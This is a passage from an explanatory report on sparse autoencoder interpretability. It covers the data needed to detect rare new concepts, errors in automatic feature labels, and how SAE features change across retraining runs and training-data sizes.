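None of these methods can name the first unfamiliar input, because they learn new entries from many examples. Better training methods may reduce the number of examples needed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) presents BeFOND, an encoder-free sparse coding model that can compensate for the slow learning of rare concepts. On language-model activations, it detected single concepts better than existing SAEs trained on substantially more data.

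A single concept activation vector needs far fewer examples, since Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images for some of theirs. But someone has to find those images and recognise what they have in common. Suppose one scan in 10,000 shows a new disease. A detector that caught every case would find 30 examples in about 300,000 scans. If it caught only 16%, as SAID did on SSB-Hard, it would need about 1.9 million scans. With a false-flag rate of 5%, a person would then have to check about 93,000 flagged scans to find the 30.

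### Labelling the new entries

New entries from an SAE need labels, and automatic labels are often wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines cases where a model's description of an entry disagreed with the existing label. Poor labels caused 43.5% of these disagreements, and the model's mistakes caused 27%. Another 18% involved entries that were active on less than 0.001% of the data, which left too few examples to describe them well. Entries for novel content are also likely to have too few examples at first.

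Developers can test a label by writing new texts that match it and checking whether those texts activate the entry. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two published labels that failed. Texts based on the label "web development instructions" did not activate their entry. Another entry was labelled as third-person singular verbs but activated on the word "Hates" in film titles.

Even correct labels give users more to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to identify which concepts from a list appeared in an image. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32, and most wanted a list of no more than 32. An inventory can be much larger than the list a user sees, but the system then has to choose which concepts to show.

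### What retraining changes

Developers could avoid add-ons by training a new SAE on broader data, but this may also change concepts that already worked. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries were shared across different starting weights. Top-K SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs.

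The amount of data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on up to 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted an entry as recovered if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its counterpart's.

| Training tokens | Entries recovered, ReLU | Entries recovered, BatchTopK |
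|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

At 50 million tokens, the reconstructions were already very close to those of the larger SAEs. A team that stopped training then could have an inventory that reconstructs activations well but whose concepts would change with more training. In one moderately similar pair, the entry from the SAE trained on 5 million tokens stood for medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart stood for mathematical expressions and code. The medical SAEs were trained on about 50 million tokens, so their concepts might also change with more data, although a narrow field may need less.

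Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the entries that change between training runs are mostly rare and individually have little effect on the reconstruction. Common concepts should therefore survive retraining better than new ones. The unstable entries fall within similar regions of activation space in each run, though their exact directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled distinct entries from several runs to build more stable SAEs that explained as much variance as before.

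An update also affects the detectors. SAID stores the average concept scores for each class. After retraining, the same position in the list may stand for a different concept, so developers have to recompute every average. SAE Boost leaves the old scores unchanged but shrinks the residuals in the new field, so a detector that uses the combined residual needs a new threshold.
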